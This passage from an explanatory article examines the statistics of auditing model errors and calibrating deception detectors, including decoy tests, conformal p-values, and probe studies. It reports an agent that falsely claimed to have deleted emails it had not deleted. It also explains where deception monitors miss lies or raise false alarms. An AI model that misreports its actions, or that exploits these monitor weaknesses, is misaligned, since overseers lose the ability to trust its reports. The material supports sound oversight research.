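2. For each property, calculate the lift on the discovery set. This is the error rate of examples with the property minus the error rate of those without it.
3. Create decoys. For each one, pick a property at random, shuffle its yes-or-no labels among the discovery examples, and calculate the lift again.
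4. Use the decoys to choose a threshold, and select every property whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
5. Confirm a selected property only if its lift on the held-out set has the same sign and is at least 10 percentage points.

For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties that reach it and D(τ) the number of decoys that do. With L properties and K decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion is

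(L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

The numerator estimates how many real properties would reach the threshold by chance. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated share of false findings at or below 10%. For example, with 41 properties and 100 decoys, one decoy reaching the threshold counts as 0.41 false findings, so at least five real properties have to reach it too. If no decoy reaches the threshold, the estimated share is zero, and even a single property can pass.

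### Six patterns in 160 questions

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on questions with a known source of difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In half of the 160 questions, getting from the project to its code took one lookup, and in the other half it took a chain of three. The model answered 102 questions correctly. With 80 examples in each set, ten properties and 200 decoys, JANUS confirmed six patterns:

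| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Held-out lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +0.27 | +0.42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +0.27 | +0.30 |
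| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Repantis and colleagues point out that the first five are versions of one pattern. Two of the combinations are misleading at face value. The percentages imply that the model missed 23 of the 40 long-chain questions with flattened tables and 29 of the 40 with ordinary tables, so flattening the tables didn't make long chains harder in this sample. The combination passed because most of the examples without it had short chains, which the model rarely got wrong. The same is true of confusing rows. The model missed 25 of the 40 long-chain questions that had them and 27 of the 40 that didn't. Shuffling the labels only among long-chain questions would test whether the second property adds anything, much as shuffling answers within each computer program did for the eye-movement data.

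JANUS confirmed none of the properties it had to test on samples from two public benchmarks. There were seven properties for MuSiQue, where each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 41 for LongBench v2, which tests reading of long documents. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2.

An earlier version of the LongBench analysis, with a different split and 34 properties, shows how the checks prevent false findings. Twenty properties had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but only one of them exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys. Its lift shrank from −0.36 on the discovery set to −0.05 on the held-out set, and its p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.28 after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for all 34 properties.

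### Decoys compared with standard corrections

An auditor doesn't need decoys to calculate a p-value for each property, because the possible arrangements of its labels can be counted exactly, as with Fisher's cups of tea. Repantis and colleagues calculated these p-values and applied standard corrections to the same properties and discovery sets:

| Selection rule | Patterns selected in the 160 questions |
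|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.05, no correction | 4 |
| Max-T at 5% | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 6 |
| JANUS at 10% | 6 |

Every selected pattern passed the held-out check, and no rule selected anything on the two public benchmarks. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% selected more patterns than the uncorrected test because its threshold for the sixth of ten p-values is 0.1 × 6/10, or 0.06. For max-T, the researchers shuffled the errors 499,999 times but not the properties, to preserve the overlap between properties, such as the five that involve long chains.

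Repantis and colleagues measured how often the rules select false patterns by shuffling the errors within the discovery and held-out sets 50,000 times and running the whole procedure on each shuffle. Shuffling removed any real relation between the properties and the errors, so every selection was false. The table shows how often each rule selected or confirmed at least one property.

| Data | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%: selected | Confirmed | JANUS: selected | Confirmed |
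|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 controlled questions | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS does badly on LongBench because 100 decoys are too few for 41 properties. A property passes if its lift is larger than every decoy's. If the 41 shuffled properties were independent, the largest of all 141 lifts would belong to one of them 29% of the time (41/141). In a separate run, increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered the rates of false selections from 22.6% to 9.8% and false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. Adding more decoys would probably not help much, because 10% is the limit the rule is designed for.

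Using one threshold for every property also makes it easier for rare properties to pass by luck, because their lifts vary more by chance. On the LongBench discovery set of 55 examples, with about half the answers wrong, the shuffled lift of a property that only four examples have would have a standard deviation of about 26 points, compared with about 14 points for a property that half the examples have. Separate p-values avoid this problem because they compare each property only with shuffled groups of the same size. Max-T has the same problem when the analyst applies it to raw lifts, although its overall false positive rate stays at 5% or below when every pattern is false.

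Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that the decoys had no advantage over the standard tests here. The held-out check helped more, cutting false reports by more than half under both methods. For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, exact p-values with Benjamini-Hochberg or max-T, followed by a held-out check, seem better than decoys.

### What a small audit can miss

The null results on the public benchmarks are weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate above a baseline of 40%. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed that property.

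| Audit size | True difference of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 controlled questions | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

An audit of LongBench's size would therefore miss a true difference of 15 points about 96% of the time. A positive result would also be weak evidence, because JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the LongBench runs where every pattern was false, more than twice the rate at which it found a real 15-point difference.

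More data would help detect differences well above 10 points. By Repantis and colleagues' planning formula, a property that half the examples have and that raises the error rate from 40% to 55% needs about 280 held-out examples for an 80% chance of passing the held-out check alone. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass that check only about half the time, however large the audit, because the observed difference is about as likely to fall below the check's 10-point minimum as above it.

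## Deception detectors and their false alarms

A benchmark audit can pool hundreds of answers, but someone monitoring a deployed model has to judge one transcript at a time. They need to know how often an honest transcript would score as high as the one they are judging, not just that deceptive transcripts tend to score higher.

### The rank of a single transcript

The conformal p-value answers this with the same formula as the permutation test. The analyst collects n transcripts known to be honest, called the calibration set, and scores them with the finished detector. The p-value of a new transcript is

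p = (1 + number of honest transcripts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

*Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) studies this method for the general problem of finding items that don't come from the same distribution as a reference set. With 200 honest transcripts, a new transcript that scores below exactly three of them has a p-value of 4/201, or about 0.02. A cutoff of p ≤ 0.01 flags every transcript that scores above the second highest of the 200.

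The method assumes that the new transcript, if honest, is exchangeable with the calibration set. The calibration transcripts therefore must not come from the detector's training data, or they would tend to score lower than new honest ones. An operator can nearly guarantee exchangeability by drawing the calibration set at random from its own traffic, but people then have to check that those transcripts are honest. Two undetected lies among the 200 could set the threshold by themselves and make the detector miss most other lies.

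A low p-value means only that few honest transcripts in the calibration set scored as high as the one being tested. An unusual honest transcript can also have a low p-value.

### How far one threshold can be off

The 1% rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator sets one threshold and keeps it. Each calibration score corresponds to the share of all honest transcripts that would score higher. If there are no ties, these 200 shares are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold's true false positive rate is the second smallest of them, which follows a Beta(2, 199) distribution with a mean of 2/201 and a central 90% range of about 0.2% to 2.4%. The true rate is above 2% for about one calibration set in eleven.

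| Honest transcripts | Flag scores above | Average false positive rate | Central 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd largest | 1.0% | 0.2–2.4% |
| 2,000 | 20th largest | 1.0% | 0.7–1.4% |
| 20,000 | 200th largest | 1.0% | 0.9–1.1% |

Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold, with a chosen level of confidence, for the calibration set in use. A detector that uses them catches fewer real cases of deception. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, an operator needs at least 299 honest transcripts, and with 299 can flag only scores above the highest honest score. With 200, even that threshold has a 13% chance of a false alarm rate above 1%.

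Reusing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different transcripts dependent. If the set contains few high scores by chance, every new transcript looks more suspicious. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that this dependence is positive, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate, again on average over calibration sets. But small p-values require a large calibration set. To report ten deceptive transcripts out of 10,000 at a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure needs ten p-values of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 honest transcripts in the calibration set.

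### A threshold from ordinary chat

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors introduced a deception probe with a threshold set on honest data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model reads the same factual statement twice, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. Its training excludes the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

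A response's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors set the threshold to flag 1% of replies from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. At that threshold, they reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile of the token scores pooled across all the calibration replies, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply and taken the 99th percentile of those averages. Correcting this lowered detection on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

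Pooling the tokens surprisingly lowered the threshold and raised detection. It would normally do the opposite, because single tokens vary more than averages. Short replies may explain the result. Suppose 97 of 100 honest replies have 200 tokens each and score low throughout, while the other three have five tokens each and score high. Those three are 3% of the replies but less than 0.1% of the tokens. The pooled threshold then lies among the scores of the long replies, and the detector flags all three short ones, for a false positive rate of 3% instead of 1%.

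### An AUROC of 0.979 and one case in five

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as agents on 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as managing email or returning a purchase. Each task put the agent under some pressure, for example by making a file unreadable or limiting how often it could query a service. A judge model compared the agent's reports with the record of what it had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit, deleted no emails, and reported deleting all the eligible ones.

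The researchers then trained a probe to detect false claims like this one. They replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agent that made the claim. On transcripts from Gemini agents, 37 with false claims and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set for 2% false positives, it caught 21 of the 37 (56.8%). At 1%, it caught only 7 (18.9%), and with so few cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 34%.

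An AUROC of 0.979 is more than nine standard deviations above chance for groups of this size, by the formula for independent items, and an AUROC of 0.60 would also have been significant. A detector with either score could still detect little at a 1% false positive rate, because rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the area under the curve. A detector that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99. Membership tests on training data have the same weakness at low false positive rates.

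A small change in a detector's threshold can also sharply change its catch rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On one family of jailbreaks, a detector's catch rate jumped from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts has a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%, so whether such a detector catches few of these attacks or all of them could depend on which prompts were sampled for calibration.

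### Sixteen turns are not sixteen transcripts

Zhang, Yan and colleagues counted detections per transcript but false positives per neutral turn. The agents took about 16 turns per task, so if turns were independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest transcripts (1 − 0.98^16).

If the AUROC compares whole transcripts, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, it rules out a rate that high. At the 2% threshold, 43% of the deceptive transcripts score below the cut-off, so they rank below every honest transcript that scores above it. These wrongly ordered pairs can make up at most 2.1% of all pairs, so at most 0.021/0.43, or about 5%, of honest transcripts can score above the cut-off. The false alarms must therefore have been concentrated in a few transcripts. A detector with more scattered false alarms could have the same rate per turn and a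 much higher rate per transcript.

The remedy is to score each transcript by its highest-scoring turn, then rank the new transcript's score among those of the honest transcripts. Max-T uses the same idea. This leaves 200 calibration scores, one per transcript, instead of 3,200. The calibration transcripts also need to be about as long as the ones being tested, because a longer transcript has more turns that could score high.

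### Probes that rank other lies backwards

A detector calibrated on perfectly matched honest text can still miss the kind of deception that matters. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on three kinds of deception in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and tested each probe on the other two kinds. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on general examples of lies and tested it on four specific kinds. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of lie as the test.

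| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Same-kind probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | False answers on instruction | Contradicting its own beliefs | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | Role-play | False answers on instruction | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Kumar, Gemma 3 4B | Role-play | Contradicting its own beliefs | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Moustafa and colleagues, Mistral Small 24B | General lies | False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
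| Moustafa and colleagues, Mistral Small 24B | General lies | Denying that it knows something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Reversing a probe with an AUROC of 0.15 would help only if the operator knew in advance which kind of lie to expect. The last column shows that the activations contain the information needed to detect the lies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often doesn't detect another.

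Natarajan and colleagues tried to find one training instruction that works for every kind of deception. Across ten test sets, their best general probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each set raised the average to 0.797. On one set of lies told under pressure, it raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Part of that improvement comes from picking the best of many probes by their test scores, as with picking the best layer, and the researchers present 0.797 as an upper limit. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train a probe for each. Running several probes adds false alarms, so the operator has to calibrate the combined alarm or make each threshold stricter.

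A successful probe may not have detected lying. In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, because the model answered truthfully despite an instruction to lie. The probe separated these from honest answers as well as it separated real lies (AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on one model), so it may have detected the instruction instead.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca replies. For a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's method, the median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies told on instruction to 0.75 on trained lies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the false positive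 rate was still 1%, the probe caught about 5% of the trained lies. Training may not be the main reason, because the probe did just as badly when a prompt produced the gender behaviour.

### When honest text changes

A detector can also raise too many false alarms when the honest text it monitors differs from the honest text used to calibrate it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate using 200 prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model it monitored. The small calibration set could explain rates up to about 9%. Calibrating on 200 real-user prompts instead gave lower rates, so the difference between the two kinds of prompts was the main problem.

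In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found larger shifts. They used lie detectors to decide which responses an expensive reviewer should check. For models with more than a billion parameters, a detector trained and tested on the same data set flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses when it caught 90% of lies. For Qwen models, a detector trained on a different data set flagged over 30%. At high detection rates, a detector trained on text written by other models flagged more than half of the truthful responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself.

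*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to email filtering, gives a bound on how much the false positive rate can rise when honest text in use differs from the honest calibration text. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is ε, the false positive rate is at most α + ε, where α is the intended rate. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose 10% of honest conversations in use are fiction and the calibration set contains none. A threshold set for 1% could then flag up to about 11% of honest conversations. If the detector flags 40% of the fiction and 1% of other honest conversations, the actual rate is 4.9%. This worry is realistic because Natarajan and colleagues report that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

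### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the detector's threshold on text from actual use. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this for a linear probe on Llama 2, the false positive rate fell from 19.8% to 4.0%, but the detection rate also fell, from 95% to 71%. On Vicuna, the detection rate fell from 77% to 40%. Some of the detector's apparent success had come from a threshold that was too low. The operator also has to repeat the calibration whenever the model or its users change.

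If the operator knows how the mix of text has changed, it can reweight the calibration scores. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes weighting each calibration example by how much more common its type is in use than in the calibration set. Suppose two of 200 calibration transcripts are fiction, but fiction makes up 10% of honest use. Each fiction transcript then carries 5% of the total weight, so the 1% threshold must be above both their scores. The weighted set is only about as informative as 110 equally weighted transcripts. Weighting can't help with types of text that the calibration set lacks. It also can't restore the guarantee if someone who has seen the calibration set writes text to exploit it.

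Broader training data can make a detector less sensitive to style. When Kumar had the models answer in styles such as pirate slang or Shakespearean English, probes trained on plain text fell to chance on the largest model. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four other styles to 0.98. This shows that the problem is at least partly in the training data. But an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch most cases at a low false-alarm rate, since AgentDecept's probe had the same AUROC and caught fewer than one in five at a rate of 1%.

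Hollinsworth and colleagues found that training the detector on the monitored model's own text also helped. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this training kept false alarms low when the detector caught as many as 90% of lies. It requires verified lies and truths from each model, which are expensive to collect. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that earlier models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said.

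Another option is a calibration method that gives a threshold only if the data are enough to certify a maximum false positive rate and a minimum detection rate together. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses one for probes that predict when a robot will fail. Its false positive targets ranged from 10% to 50%, which would be far too high for detecting rare deception.

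### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and gives a false report on one in 1,000 of them. That makes 100 deceptive transcripts and 99,900 honest ones. The table applies AgentDecept's detection and false positive rates to these transcripts, treating the false positive rates as rates per transcript.

| Threshold | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
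|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

These shares are optimistic because the benchmark measured false positives per turn rather than per transcript. If 5% of honest transcripts exceeded the 2% threshold, only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

The same detector looks much better on the benchmark, where 11% of the transcripts contained false claims. At the 2% threshold, it would flag 21 deceptive transcripts and about six honest ones, so 78% of its alarms would be correct. The rate of deception across the nine models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

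A stricter threshold doesn't always make alarms more reliable. Lowering the false positive rate from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the detections, though with 37 cases this could partly be luck. A detector that catches 57% of deceptive transcripts would need a false positive rate of about 0.06% for half of its alarms to be real. To be 95% sure of a rate that low, an operator would need about 5,300 honest transcripts, all scoring below the threshold.

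The alarms can still save work if people review them. At the 2% threshold, a reviewer would read about 36 flagged transcripts for each real case, compared with 1,000 when picking at random. The reviewer would also miss 43 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, because the detector would not flag them.
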